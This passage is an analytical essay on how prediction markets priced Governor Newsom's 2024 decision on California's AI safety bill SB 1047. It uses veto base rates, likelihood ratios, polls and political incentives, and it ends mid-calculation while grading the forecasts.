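The details of the vote gave traders some reason to think Newsom was less likely to sign. One reply to *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* guessed, from the Assembly's no votes and abstentions, that few bills reached Newsom's desk with so much Democratic dissent, though the writer hadn't checked. The Assembly's vote settled whether the bill would pass and, if the guess was right, slightly lowered the chance that Newsom would sign it. The legislature had also sent Newsom several other AI bills, as Andrews reported, so he could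 act on AI without signing this one.

The undated 50% in that question's title is the closest surviving figure to the vote, but nobody can calculate an August price from it without knowing how likely traders thought the bill was to pass. If they had thought passage 96% likely, the earlier price would have been 48%, and passage would have raised it by only two points.

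## How did the price move while the bill was on Newsom's desk?

After the legislature passed SB 1047, changes in the enactment price reflected changes in what traders expected Newsom to do. He had given little indication of what he would do until 17 September, when he talked about the bill on stage in San Francisco and the Polymarket price fell from 46% to 20%. That is the largest movement with a known date in the bill's price history, but prices are known for only three days that month.

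| September 2024 | Event | Enactment price |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | AI company employees ask Newsom to sign | – |
| 16 | Opponents update their open letter asking for a veto | – |
| 17 | Newsom discusses the bill at Dreamforce and signs five narrower AI bills | Polymarket: 46%, then 20% |
| 19 | Newsom signs three more narrow AI bills | – |
| 20 | No major news | Manifold: 23 to 26% |
| 24 | Hollywood figures campaign for the bill | – |
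| 27 | A Brookings commentary asks Newsom to judge the bill by its text | – |
| 28 | Newsom's veto of a driverless truck bill becomes public | – |
| 29 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Polymarket: about 0.1% after the news |

### Before Dreamforce

Newsom gave his best-known hint in May, when he warned at a summit on generative AI in San Francisco that over-regulation could put California in a perilous position. He was talking about AI laws in general, and he could hold that view and still sign a bill he thought well designed. Traders had all summer to take the warning into account, so it can't explain a fall in September.

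Meanwhile, both sides were writing to Newsom. On 9 September, current and former employees of the leading AI companies sent him a letter asking him to sign the bill. The letter, which Geoffrey Hinton also signed, warned that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", as quoted by California Compute, a website critical of the veto. Many of the employees were contradicting their own employers, which gave their opinion of the bill some weight. But the letter helped traders predict Newsom's decision only if it was likely to persuade him.

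The opponents' *Open Letter*, which was still gaining signatories on 16 September, argued that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and have a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses. Another coalition objected, in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, that the bill would make California more like Europe, where, in its view, technology laws had held back innovation.

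No dated price shows whether any of these letters moved traders. The "~50%" chance of a veto in the LessWrong question probably dates from these weeks, and it is consistent with Polymarket's 46% before the fall. Traders seem to have thought a veto was about as likely as not.

### What Newsom said on 17 September

Newsom gave a friendly interview on a Tuesday in front of a technology audience at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. The interviewer was Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, who is godfather to Newsom's oldest child, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

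TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) has the fullest account of Newsom's key remarks. He said California had spent the last couple of years working towards "rational regulation that supports risk taking, but not recklessness". He said SB 1047 made this harder because of its "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". Open-source developers publish models that anyone can download and modify. Many start-ups built their products on Meta's Llama models, and Meta had been holding events in San Francisco to rally them against the bill.

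He also asked which risks of AI were "demonstrable" and which were "hypothetical". "I can't solve for everything," he said. "What can we solve for?" The distinction counted against SB 1047, because nobody had yet used AI to cause the kind of disaster the bill was meant to prevent.

That day Newsom signed five bills on problems that had already appeared, such as deceptive election videos and digital copies of actors. *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*, a San Francisco Chronicle story republished by Government Technology, reports that he signed some of them on stage and admitted that this was a bit of a "stunt". He called the bills "surgical", but said SB 1047 had "created its own weather system" and that he wasn't sure many of the people with feelings about it had read it.

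Newsom also made some remarks that were more encouraging for the bill's supporters. He spoke of "a deep sense of responsibility" to address the more extreme concerns about AI, which even the technology's strongest promoters shared. TechCrunch also reported him suggesting that people had probably overstated how much signing SB 1047 would disrupt the industry overnight. He was worried about the effect of signing the wrong bills over several years. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024), published the same day, included the warning about "wrong bills" but not his remark about overstated disruption. Anyone who traded on the Bloomberg story alone therefore had a slightly worse impression of the bill's chances than someone who had heard him speak.

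Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that day that he hadn't decided. He said SB 1047 was one of those bills where "it depends on who the last person was on the call". *Newsom signs bills to protect performers and fight deepfakes* (Lee, 2024) also quotes him as saying that "regardless of what happens on 1047, that's not the last word". He mentioned that two leaders in the field, whom he wouldn't name, had been arguing about the bill backstage.

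An earlier, syndicated version of the story, Lee's *Gov. Newsom signs AI-related bills regulating Hollywood actor replicas and deep fakes*, wrongly states that Newsom "did not address" the bill in his conversation with Benioff. The print version omits this claim. A trader who saw only the syndicated version would have learned that Newsom was undecided but missed his remark about a chilling effect.

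### A likelihood ratio of 3.4

Because Mowshowitz gives no hour for the Polymarket fall, the link to Dreamforce is an inference, though a safe one: nothing else known to have happened that day would explain a drop of 26 points. In odds, the price went from

0.46 / 0.54 ≈ 0.85 to 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25,

and the likelihood ratio is

0.85 / 0.25 ≈ 3.4.

Traders treated the day's news as about 3.4 times as likely if Newsom was going to veto the bill as if he was going to let it become law. For instance, they might have thought he would talk like this 68% of the time if he was going to veto it and 20% of the time if he wasn't. If Mowshowitz rounded both prices to the nearest point, the true ratio is between about 3.2 and 3.6.

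The ratio covers everything traders learned that day, and no single remark had to carry all of it. If the comments on stage had a ratio of 2.5 in favour of a veto, "not the last word" had 1.25, and the signing of the narrower bills had 1.1, the total would be

2.5 × 1.25 × 1.1 ≈ 3.4.

These three figures are invented, but they show how a fairly strong signal and two weak ones can more than halve a price.

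Mowshowitz also looked for a stock market reaction and found no substantial movement in technology shares on 17 September. He took this as evidence that the bill was no great threat to the industry. It is weaker evidence of whether Polymarket traders had read Newsom correctly. If SB 1047 would have cut a company's value by 1%, a 26-point fall in the chance of enactment should have raised its share price by about a quarter of one percent, which is less than most technology shares move on an ordinary day. Only a much larger expected effect would have been noticeable.

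### Did the remarks deserve that much weight?

The first argument for a large fall is that Newsom chose to criticise the bill by name, when politicians usually praise innovation and safety in general terms before a difficult decision. He repeated the opponents' main argument, including the phrase "chilling effect" and the example of open-source AI. The phrase is common, so it doesn't show that he had read their letter, but he had clearly absorbed their case. He offered no comparable praise for anything in the bill.

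Newsom's contrast between "surgical" bills and SB 1047 also seems to hint at a veto, since a governor who plans to sign a bill rarely explains why other bills on the subject are better designed. His comment that SB 1047 was "not the last word" sounds like an attempt to console people he was about to disappoint, although he could have meant it for either side.

The setting is the main reason for caution. TechCrunch raised the possibility that Newsom was tailoring his remarks to a technology audience. A governor who planned to sign the bill would also have wanted to show this audience that he took its worries seriously, perhaps more so than one who planned to veto it. If Newsom was almost certain to express sympathy for the industry at a technology conference whatever he had decided, that sympathy had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and was little evidence of a veto. The specificity of his criticism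 was still informative.

Newsom's statement that he was undecided should have moved the price very little, because governors say this until they announce a decision, whether or not they have already made one. *California's AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024), a briefing published the next day by the consultancy Oxford Analytica, repeated the statement without drawing a conclusion from it. Wiener told reporters on the 17th that Newsom's general comments about supporting both innovation and regulation were consistent with SB 1047, but as the bill's author he would have said so in any case.

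Newsom may also have meant what he said and been testing how donors, unions and the press would react over the following days. Some support for this reading appeared only after the veto, when the Los Angeles Times published more of his remarks. "Honestly, I take advantage of opportunities like this," he had told the paper, describing how he stood backstage and watched two people argue about whether he should sign.

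An example with invented numbers shows how much this possibility matters. Say that before Dreamforce there was a 30% chance that Newsom had settled on a veto, a 20% chance that he had settled on approval, and a 50% chance that he was undecided and equally likely to go either way. The enactment price should be 20 + 25 = 45%. Now say that a governor set on a veto makes such remarks 80% of the time, one set on approval 10% of the time, and an undecided one 50% of the time. After the remarks, the chances are

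- settled on a veto: 24 / 51 ≈ 47%
- settled on approval: 2 / 51 ≈ 4%
- undecided: 25 / 51 ≈ 49%

and the enactment price should be 4 + 49/2 ≈ 28%. To bring it down to 20%, traders must also have concluded that an undecided Newsom was leaning towards a veto, with only about a one in three chance of approving the bill.

A ratio of 3.4 looks reasonable, if a little high for comments made to such a friendly audience. Any ratio from 2 to 4 would be easy to defend, which means a price between 18% and 30% after the remarks. The commentator Dean Ball later argued that the remarks had made the veto obvious, which would require a much higher ratio.

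### Did the price recover?

The next surviving prices are from Manifold on 20 September, when the chance of enactment was 23 to 26%. That is slightly higher than Polymarket's 20%, but it may not be a recovery, because the two sites had different traders and no Manifold price from just before Dreamforce is available. If Manifold had also started at 46%, its traders reacted a little less strongly than Polymarket's, with a likelihood ratio of 2.4 to 2.9.

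Prices in Manifold's smaller markets could also be slow to reflect news. The same saved page shows a 61% chance that SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, would become law in 2024, although Newsom had signed it the day before. *Governor Newsom signs bills to crack down on sexually explicit deepfakes* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) lists it as one of three bills he signed. Either nobody had corrected the price or the page was showing an old figure. The SB 1047 markets had far more attention, and their prices agreed with one another, but the SB 942 price is a reason not to read much into a difference of a few points between two sites.

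The new signatures were ambiguous because they showed that Newsom was willing to regulate AI but also gave him a record to point to if he rejected the most controversial bill. *California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills* (Lazzaro, 2024) noted that 38 more were waiting, so he would have plenty of chances to add to that record.

On 24 September, The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* reported that members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA were using their fame to campaign for SB 1047. More than 125 people from the entertainment industry signed a letter to Newsom, including the actors Mark Hamill and Pedro Pascal, the director J.J. Abrams and the producer Shonda Rhimes. They wrote that they wanted to believe he would stand up for everyone and "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI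 safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The bill's supporters counted more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office during the month.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, answered with an AI-generated rock song that included the line "veto the chains that hold us down". On 27 September, the Brookings commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed provisions that opponents had misdescribed, including the "kill switch" and the range of developers covered, and asked Newsom to base his decision on the bill's text.

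These appeals would have needed a combined likelihood ratio of 3.4 in the bill's favour to bring the price back from 20% to 46%, making them as strong as everything that happened on 17 September was against it. That seems unlikely. Newsom had already addressed a grievance actors had against AI companies by signing two bills on digital replicas, and their union had backed SB 1047 before he spoke at Dreamforce. A public campaign can also be a bad sign, because supporters have less reason to mount one when they expect a signature. But Newsom had said that the decision might depend on the last person to call him, and a trader who took this literally would have given late lobbying more weight.

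Even without any news, the price could have drifted upwards because of the chance that the bill would lapse into law. On 20 September, Manifold's three-way market put a signature at 17%, a veto at 77% and a lapse at 6%. A signature or veto could come on any day, but a lapse could happen only at the deadline. If half of all possible signatures and vetoes would have come by 25 September, and none had, the remaining chances would be in the proportions 8.5 to 38.5 to 6. The enactment price should then be

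(8.5 + 6) / 53 ≈ 27%,

up from 23%, although nobody had learned anything about Newsom's opinion of the bill. Governors often leave contested bills until last, so the real effect was probably smaller.

On Saturday 28 September, Newsom's office released his veto message on a bill that would have required human operators in heavy driverless trucks. The Teamsters, a powerful union, had backed the bill, and Newsom had vetoed a similar one the year before. He had again rejected a restriction on new technology despite pressure from organised labour, which was also part of the coalition for SB 1047, so the news should have lowered the price a little. But no price from 21 to 28 September has turned up, so we don't know whether it recovered or fell further that week.

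### The afternoon of 29 September

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on a Sunday, one day before the deadline. A trader who commented under the main Manifold market said the Wall Street Journal probably broke the news. The trader had no direct evidence of how the paper got the story, but assumed that someone close to Newsom had leaked the decision with his permission, because the story's subtitle matched Newsom's explanation that he wanted "more encompassing rules".

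The Office of the Governor of California (2024) published the veto announcement as a list of new initiatives for safe and responsible AI, with a title that didn't mention the veto. Anyone watching the governor's website for a headline about SB 1047 could have missed it, so newspaper alerts and social media were probably faster ways to find out.

News of the veto was public by 1:40 pm Pacific time at the latest, almost two hours before the 3:26 pm timestamp on Fortune's story. A Manifold trader linked to three X threads that attacked Newsom's stated reasons for the veto, and the numbers in their URLs show that they were posted at 1:40, 1:51 and 2:12 pm. Dividing such a number by 2²² gives the post's time in milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010.

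The San Francisco 49ers had kicked off a home game at about one o'clock. Ball suspected that Newsom had timed the veto to the game so that fewer people would notice. The times fit, but on a Sunday afternoon in football season that could easily be a coincidence.

The last trades are consistent with an ordinary reaction to public news. On Manifold, one user bought 1,000 mana of No and commented that the stated reason for the veto was hard to believe, so this purchase came after the announcement. On Polymarket, Yes ended at about 0.1 cents, according to Struct's list. A fall from 20% to 0.1% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 250, so traders treated the announcement as almost conclusive.

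It is harder to tell whether the price began to fall before the news, because neither Struct's list, which starts after the fall, nor the Manifold copies give clock times for the trades. Newsom's staff and the journalists preparing the story could have known about the decision that morning, and anyone who did had a reason to trade on it. If No still cost 80 cents, each share would bring a profit of 20 cents, or 25%, within a day or two.

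Polymarket's blockchain records give the time of every trade, so they could show whether the price fell before the Wall Street Journal published its story. A fall in the hour before publication would suggest a leak, especially if a few new accounts had bought most of the No shares. A gradual decline over the weekend would be weaker evidence, because traders had seen the truck veto on Saturday and could have guessed that Newsom would veto SB 1047 too.

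## Why did informed traders disagree about the chance of a veto?

In early September 2024, Manifold traders thought Newsom was about as likely to veto SB 1047 as to let it become law. Akash, a LessWrong user, found this puzzling because Newsom vetoed only about 15% of the bills that reached him. He asked Ryan Greenblatt, Eric Neyman and Neel Nanda, the traders with the largest No positions, about it.

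The exchange took place after 28 August, since one participant cited the Assembly's no votes. It was probably before 17 September, because nobody mentioned Newsom's remarks at Dreamforce, and a veto price near 50% would have been out of date soon after them.

Nanda answered that a veto was about 80% likely. Another trader agreed with his reasoning but put the chance at about 60%. The second trader was probably Greenblatt or Neyman, because the reply mentions a Manifold position on the same side. Both estimates favoured buying No, but they justified bets of very different sizes. If a No share costs 50 cents, a trader who thinks a veto is 80% likely expects to make 30 cents per share, and one who thinks it is 60% likely expects to make 10. Under the Kelly rule, the first trader would stake 60% of their money and the second 20%.

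All three worked on AI safety, and their bets against the bill did not mean they disliked it. Neyman later called SB 1047 "my absolute favorite AI safety bill" in *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, so wishful thinking would have pushed him towards Yes.

For the price to stay near 50%, other people had to keep buying Yes. Suppose they all trusted the 15% figure and everyone on the No side agreed with Nanda. If the No side had 54% of the money, the wealth-weighted average would be

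0.54 × 80 + 0.46 × 15 ≈ 50%.

### How often did Newsom veto bills?

Akash's figure was right. Micheli (2023) counted 156 vetoes among 1,046 bills (14.9%) in *Overview of 2023 Bill Actions by Governor Newsom*, which covers the latest full year a trader could look up. Capitol Weekly puts the average at 15% for the decade up to 2024, which includes several years under Newsom's predecessor, Jerry Brown.

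| Year | Bills sent to Newsom | Vetoed | Veto rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 836 | about 65 | just under 8% |
| 2022 | 1,166 | 169 | 14.5% |
| 2023 | 1,046 | 156 | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 1,206 | 189 | 15.7% |
| 2025 | 917 | 123 | 13.4% |

The exception is 2021, when Newsom vetoed bills at about half the rate of his first year in office, according to KQED (2021). A trader who pooled the three years before 2024 would have calculated a veto rate of about 13%.

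The annual rate is slightly too low for a bill like SB 1047, because it includes bills that reached Newsom earlier in the year, and he signed nearly all of those. In 2024 he vetoed 183 of the nearly 1,000 bills he acted on after the legislature adjourned, or about 18% (CalMatters, 2024). Capitol Weekly's total for the year is only six vetoes higher, so if the two counts used the same rules, he vetoed about 3% of the 200 or so bills he acted on before adjournment. Traders couldn't have known the 2024 figures in early September, but they could have guessed that the late bills would include more of the difficult ones.

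SB 1047 was still on Newsom's desk in the last week, but that was no sign of a veto. In 2024 he vetoed late bills at about the same rate as earlier ones, although one might expect a governor to save the bills he dislikes for last. With four days left, he had vetoed 102 of the 526 bills he had decided since adjournment, or 19%, and had 465 still to decide, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. He finished with 183 vetoes, so he vetoed 81 of the last 465 bills, or 17%.

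The bill's passage also gave traders no reason to put the chance of a veto below 15%. That rate counts only bills that reached Newsom, so it already allows for any bills that legislative leaders dropped to spare him a veto. Mowshowitz had argued in August that a bill Newsom openly opposed probably wouldn't reach him, but anyone who lowered the 15% because SB 1047 had passed would have counted the same evidence twice.

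### Which bills resembled SB 1047?

Newsom's overall veto rate was a weak guide to SB 1047's chances because most of the thousand bills he considers each year have little in common with it. KQED found that most of the bills he vetoed in 2021 cost more than the state had budgeted, clashed with work his administration had already begun, or repeated ideas he had rejected before. Many such vetoes are routine. CalMatters reported that in 2025 he vetoed four bills by the same senator over cost, in nearly identical words.

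The most common reasons for a veto hardly applied to SB 1047, since its prominent opponents weren't complaining about the state budget. In that respect it was safer than the average bill. But Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi all opposed it, and few bills face opposition like that. Nanda gave the base rate of vetoes little weight because he thought the controversy was too unusual for ordinary bills to be a useful guide.

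Akash had started with the opposite impression, writing in the original question that SB 1047 hadn't seemed very controversial among California politicians. Both houses had passed it comfortably, but a wide margin offers limited protection against a veto. In 2023, Newsom vetoed a cannabis café bill that had passed by wider margins. Having a Democratic author doesn't offer much protection either. Capitol Weekly found that Democrats had written 90.5% of the Assembly bills and 98% of the Senate bills he vetoed in 2025. Those shares are high mainly because Democrats write most of the bills that pass, but they show that Newsom regularly rejects his own party's bills.

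A better comparison group would be bills with as much Democratic dissent as SB 1047, but no published count of how often Newsom vetoed such bills has turned up. The 2023 totals at least show what a count would have to find. Suppose that 2% of the 890 bills Newsom signed that year had this much dissent, which is about 18 bills. For the group to have a 54% veto rate, matching Polymarket's 46% enactment price, about 21 of the 156 vetoed bills would need to have had it too:

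21 / (21 + 18) ≈ 54%.

Dissent would then be almost seven times as common among vetoed bills as among signed ones. That is possible, because legislators sometimes vote no on bills they expect the governor to reject, but it would be a strong relationship. Anyone with the roll calls could test it.

There are examples of how Newsom treated bills that the technology industry opposed, but no veto rate. He vetoed one driverless truck bill in 2023 and another in 2024, but in 2022 he had signed the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a children's online privacy law that the technology trade group NetChoice then sued to block. These are a few remembered cases rather than a systematic sample, but they show that he did not always do what the industry wanted.

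The other AI bills of 2024 seem the most comparable to SB 1047, and Newsom signed most of the well-known ones. He said he signed 17 in all, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* by Dean Ball, who approved of the veto. Calculating a veto rate would also require a list of the AI bills Newsom rejected. Subtracting the signed bills from a total doesn't work, because people counted AI bills differently. Lazzaro counted 38 still pending in September, more than twice the number Newsom said he signed in the whole session.

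Traders couldn't use the final list anyway. By 20 September they knew of eight narrower AI bills he had signed. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a rate from a few cases, adds one success and one failure to the record. For eight signatures and no vetoes it gives

(8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 90%

for the next signature. But the first eight were not a random draw, since a governor has every reason to sign the easy bills early and on stage.

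Most of the 17 bills also placed much lighter duties on AI developers. Mowshowitz describes them as mostly a mixture of disclosure rules and measures against deepfakes. Ball called SB 1047 "sweeping" by comparison and thought it covered too much at once. The main exception is AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted material. It has no threshold for size or cost, so it also covers small companies and open models. Mowshowitz thought it might cause AI companies serious trouble over copyright. Newsom still signed it, which suggests that he didn't object to every duty on developers. But it tested his loyalties less than SB 1047 did, because nobody had fought a comparable public battle over it.

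### What the polls showed

Akash also pointed out that the polls favoured SB 1047. Both sides had used polls to argue their case. Scott Alexander's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, in Astral Codex Ten, accused opponents of commissioning a poll with loaded wording. People had suspected the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group whose polls showed strong support, of the same thing. The institute then worked with Ball, a critic of the bill, to write a question both sides could accept, and they randomised the order in which people heard the arguments for and against.

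With this wording, 62% of respondents supported the bill and 25% opposed it. The institute's earlier poll had found 59% to 20%, so the lead shrank only from 39 points to 37. Majorities of Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%) supported the bill. When the poll asked which side people agreed with more, the lead was 26 points (54% to 28%). The new wording largely removed the grounds for the complaint that the institute had manufactured the result.

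It did not show that voters cared. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, accepted the objection that few people had thought about it. Suppose that 2% of voters felt strongly enough to change their vote over it and that they split as the poll did. Signing the bill would gain a politician

0.02 × (62 − 25) ≈ 0.7 points.

The bill's popularity in a poll of Californians could matter in a close election, but Newsom was in his second term and could not run for governor again. The voters who might matter to him next were Democrats in other states, whom the poll didn't cover. Popularity should still have made a signature somewhat more likely, but it was weak evidence compared with the views of people Newsom knew personally.

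### What did Newsom stand to gain or lose?

Nanda's 80% estimate came from a simple model of Newsom's incentives, which didn't depend on whether Newsom thought the bill was good policy. Signing it would annoy the technology industry and Pelosi, while vetoing it would annoy people with less power over his future.

Akash's best reply was that legislators had much the same incentives, including technology donors. Although Pelosi spoke up late, members of at least one house still had time to change their votes. If this pressure hadn't stopped the legislature, why would it stop the governor? Akash thought the most likely answer was that Newsom hoped for a career in national politics and therefore depended more on party leaders and large donors.

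Nanda's side agreed and added that Newsom would face more blame than any legislator. An Assembly member who voted for SB 1047 was one of 48, and few people outside the district would remember the vote, while Newsom would be deciding alone. Thirteen Assembly members had avoided choosing a side by not voting, but Newsom couldn't, because opponents would also blame him if he let the bill become law without his signature. Legislators may also have resented Pelosi's interference in state business, so her statement could have hardened their support for the bill while still worrying Newsom.

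Participants disagreed about how much Pelosi mattered. One believed she had never before spoken out against a state bill by a California Democrat. If so, her opposition was a strong sign of how much she cared, but there were no earlier cases from which to estimate its effect on a governor. Another pointed out that she would be 88 by the next presidential election, so Newsom had less reason to fear her in the long run than her reputation suggested.

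Newsom's presidential ambitions didn't clearly favour a veto either. Akash suggested that he might not want to look soft on big technology companies, might have more to lose by defying the legislature, and might want AI companies to be more open about their work. His record with the industry was also mixed. He was generally on good terms with it, but he had once promoted a "data dividend", which would have made technology companies share their profits from personal data with the public.

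The most detailed account of Newsom's ties to the industry is Alexander's article, which appeared after the veto. It draws on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, who had just lost and had reason to blame the opponents' influence rather than their arguments. They pointed to Ron Conway, a billionaire investor who was one of Newsom's closest allies and largest donors. In the 2021 recall election, Conway helped organise technology companies on Newsom's side and gave $200,000 to the campaign. He apparently lobbied against SB 1047, though Alexander wasn't sure whether he was protecting his investments or sincerely thought the bill would harm innovation. Alexander also named two other well-connected opponents, the investors Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan.

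Conway's donations were three years old by 2024, so traders could have found them. Alexander reported a more speculative claim: according to insiders, Pelosi was working quietly against Wiener because he was popular enough to challenge her daughter Christine for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Mowshowitz also mentioned speculation that powerful people did not want to give Wiener a big win. If either story was true, people who followed San Francisco politics knew something that AI researchers on Manifold probably didn't.

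After the veto, the incentive case quickly became the standard explanation among the bill's supporters. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* called the outcome "depressingly predictable". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Sad times for AI safety*, recalled that many observers had warned that Newsom would follow his ambitions or his strongest lobbyists. Some people did argue this beforehand in the LessWrong exchange, but those who accepted the argument couldn't agree on whether it implied a 60% or an 80% chance of a veto. The later articles make the outcome sound far more certain than that.

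Newsom may also simply have believed the bill would harm the industry, or doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz listed honest concern about innovation alongside lobbying and presidential ambition as possible reasons for the veto. The distinction mattered less to traders than to the bill's supporters, because all three made a veto more likely. But traders couldn't treat them as three separate pieces of evidence, because a governor who spends years among technology investors may come to share their opinions, and their lobbying and his sincere doubts would then have the same origin.

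### How much evidence does a 50% price need?

The two cases can be put on one scale by asking how strong the evidence for a veto must be to move someone away from the base rate. Starting from a 15% chance of a veto, the odds of the bill becoming law are 0.85 / 0.15 ≈ 5.67. Polymarket's 46% before Dreamforce corresponds to odds of about 0.85, so traders needed evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of

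5.67 / 0.85 ≈ 6.7

in favour of a veto. Reaching 20% takes 5.67 / 0.25 ≈ 23. The difference between the two is the ratio of 3.4 that traders gave to the news of 17 September.

The result also depends on the starting point. The last row supposes that Newsom vetoes half of all bitterly contested bills, an invented figure.

| Starting veto rate | To reach a 54% chance of a veto | To reach 60% | To reach 80% |
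|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (Newsom in 2021) | 13.5 | 17 | 46 |
| 15% (typical year) | 6.7 | 8.5 | 23 |
| 18% (after adjournment, 2024) | 5.3 | 6.8 | 18 |
| 50% (contested bills, invented) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 4 |

Much of the argument on LessWrong was therefore about which row to start in. Someone who thinks of SB 1047 as one of a thousand bills needs strong evidence to reach even 54%, while someone who thinks of it as one of the year's few major lobbying battles starts close to that figure. Both can be right, as long as they don't count the controversy twice, first to choose the row and then again as evidence.

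Could the facts known in early September carry a ratio of 6.7? Take a typical year in which Newsom vetoes 150 bills and signs 850, and suppose that a major industry fights 10% of the vetoed bills and 3% of the signed ones. That campaign has a likelihood ratio of 3.3 and raises the chance of a veto from 15% to 37%. If Pelosi's opposition and the Democratic dissent together have a ratio of 2, the chance rises to

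0.15 / 0.85 × 3.3 × 2 ≈ 1.18 to 1, or 54%.

The polls and union support lower the estimated chance of a veto, with a ratio of perhaps 0.8, and Newsom's warning in May about over-regulation raises it, with a ratio of perhaps 1.25. The two cancel out, so the estimate stays at 54%.

None of these inputs is extreme, so a price near 50% was reasonable given the evidence. Nanda's 80% required a stronger assumption. For example, if a major industry fights 20% of vetoed bills but only 2% of signed ones, the first ratio becomes 10 and the chance of a veto is about 78%. His disagreement with the market was therefore about a matter of fact, namely how much more often a powerful industry opposed the bills Newsom vetoed than the bills he signed. Nobody in the exchange had data on this. They had the 15% figure, which was accurate but too general, and a plausible but unquantified account of Newsom's motives.

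After Dreamforce, the two No traders should have multiplied their odds of a veto by the same ratio of 3.4. Nanda's odds would have risen from 4 to 1 (80%) to 13.6 to 1 (93%), and the other trader's estimate would have risen from 60% to about 84%. On 20 September, Manifold's three-way market priced a veto at 77%, so both would still have had a reason to buy No, even though the price had almost reached Nanda's original 80%.

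## Did the markets misprice the veto?

Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047, wrote after the veto that it had been "obvious to everyone paying attention" since Newsom's remark about a chilling effect, and that the prediction markets had been "low-iq throughout, maybe not enough trading". Mowshowitz quoted the post and asked why the people who found the veto obvious had not taken the "Free Money", given that traders on Polymarket and Manifold clearly hadn't treated it as certain.

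Ball had already predicted the veto in late August, before the legislature voted. Asked by the host of The Cognitive Revolution to forecast what would happen to the bill, he said the legislature would pass it and the governor would veto it. In the same conversation, he guessed that Elon Musk wanted the bill to pass, shortly before Musk said so in public.

But Ball gave no probability for the veto. Someone might say "I believe the governor will veto it" with 60% or 95% confidence. Polymarket's traders also leaned towards a veto before Dreamforce, at 54%, so they and Ball may have disagreed only about how likely it was. Nobody can measure that difference without a number from him.

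If "obvious" means 95%, someone who had agreed with the price of 46% on the morning of 17 September would have had to treat the day's news as about 16 times as likely from a governor heading for a veto. Traders settled on 3.4. For remarks made to a friendly technology audience, 16 is hard to defend. Ball may not have needed it, though, since he expected a veto already. From a starting point of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, the traders' own ratio gives

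3 × 3.4 ≈ 10 to 1, or 91%.

### What the free money would have paid

Once Yes had fallen to 20 cents, a No share on Polymarket cost about 80 cents. Twelve days later, the veto made it worth a dollar, a return of 25%. Holders could sell at about 99.8 cents once the news was out, without waiting for the contract to close. Struct shows no trading fees, and at 5% a year, 80 cents would have earned about an eighth of a cent in interest over the twelve days.

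But a buyer risked 80 cents to win 20, so the bet's appeal depended on how sure the buyer was. The table also shows the effect of a 2% cost each way for moving dollars into cryptocurrency and back, though the 2% is a guess.

| Buyer's estimate of a veto | Expected return at 80 cents | After 2% each way | Share of money to stake under the Kelly rule, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | −4% | 0% |
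| 85% | 6% | 2% | 25% |
| 90% | 13% | 8% | 50% |
| 95% | 19% | 14% | 75% |
| 99% | 24% | 19% | 95% |

Betting No was excellent if the chance of a veto was 95%, but if the chance was 84%, the expected return after costs was under 1%. The more cautious of the two No traders on LessWrong should have arrived at the 84% estimate after Dreamforce.

Most of the people who followed SB 1047 closely were American and couldn't lawfully bet on Polymarket. They could use Manifold, but there was less to gain there. At the donation rate Manifold introduced in the spring of 2024, 1,000 mana was worth $1 to charity, so the most successful trader in the main market made a profit of about 54,000 mana, worth about $54 in donations.

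*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports that Manifold announced its cash-prize "sweepcash" markets on 18 September, the day after Dreamforce. So nobody could have used them to bet against the price of 46%.

They were also shallow. When Rasooly and Rozzi traded in 110 of them that winter, it cost $15.72 on average to move a price by four points. That matches an automated market maker with about 188 Yes and 188 No shares at a price of 50%. In a pool of that depth, someone who bought No until its price rose from 75% to 95% would have spent about $494 and collected $559 after a veto. After Manifold's 5% withdrawal fee, the profit would have been $37. The SB 1047 pool may have been deeper, and other users' standing offers could have added to it, but even at five times the depth, the profit would have been less than $200.

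So a confident person had ordinary reasons not to bet, and Mowshowitz's question does not prove that nobody was confident. It does count against the word "everyone". Polymarket had 519 traders on this contract, some of them surely paying attention, and it charged no trading fee. The price could stay near 20% only if people kept offering about 20 cents for a share that Ball considered almost worthless.

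Traders buying No pushed its price from 54 to 80 cents on 17 September. Anyone who had bought at 54 cents made an 85% return by the end of the month.

### What one veto proves

Brier scores, where lower is better, give a first ranking of the forecasts.

| Forecast | Chance given to the bill becoming law | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who kept to the 15% veto rate | 85% | 0.72 |
| Polymarket before Dreamforce | 46% | 0.21 |
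| No trader who put a veto at 60% | 40% | 0.16 |
| Manifold on 20 September | 23 to 26% | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| Polymarket after Dreamforce | 20% | 0.04 |
| Neel Nanda, who put a veto at 80% | 20% | 0.04 |

Nanda probably gave his figure before Dreamforce, so he earned the same score as Polymarket's later price with less information. For a rough grade of the whole month, suppose that Polymarket stood at 46% every day from 29 August to 16 September and at 20% from then until the day before the veto. The average is

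(19 × 0.21 + 12 × 0.04) / 31 ≈ 0.15,

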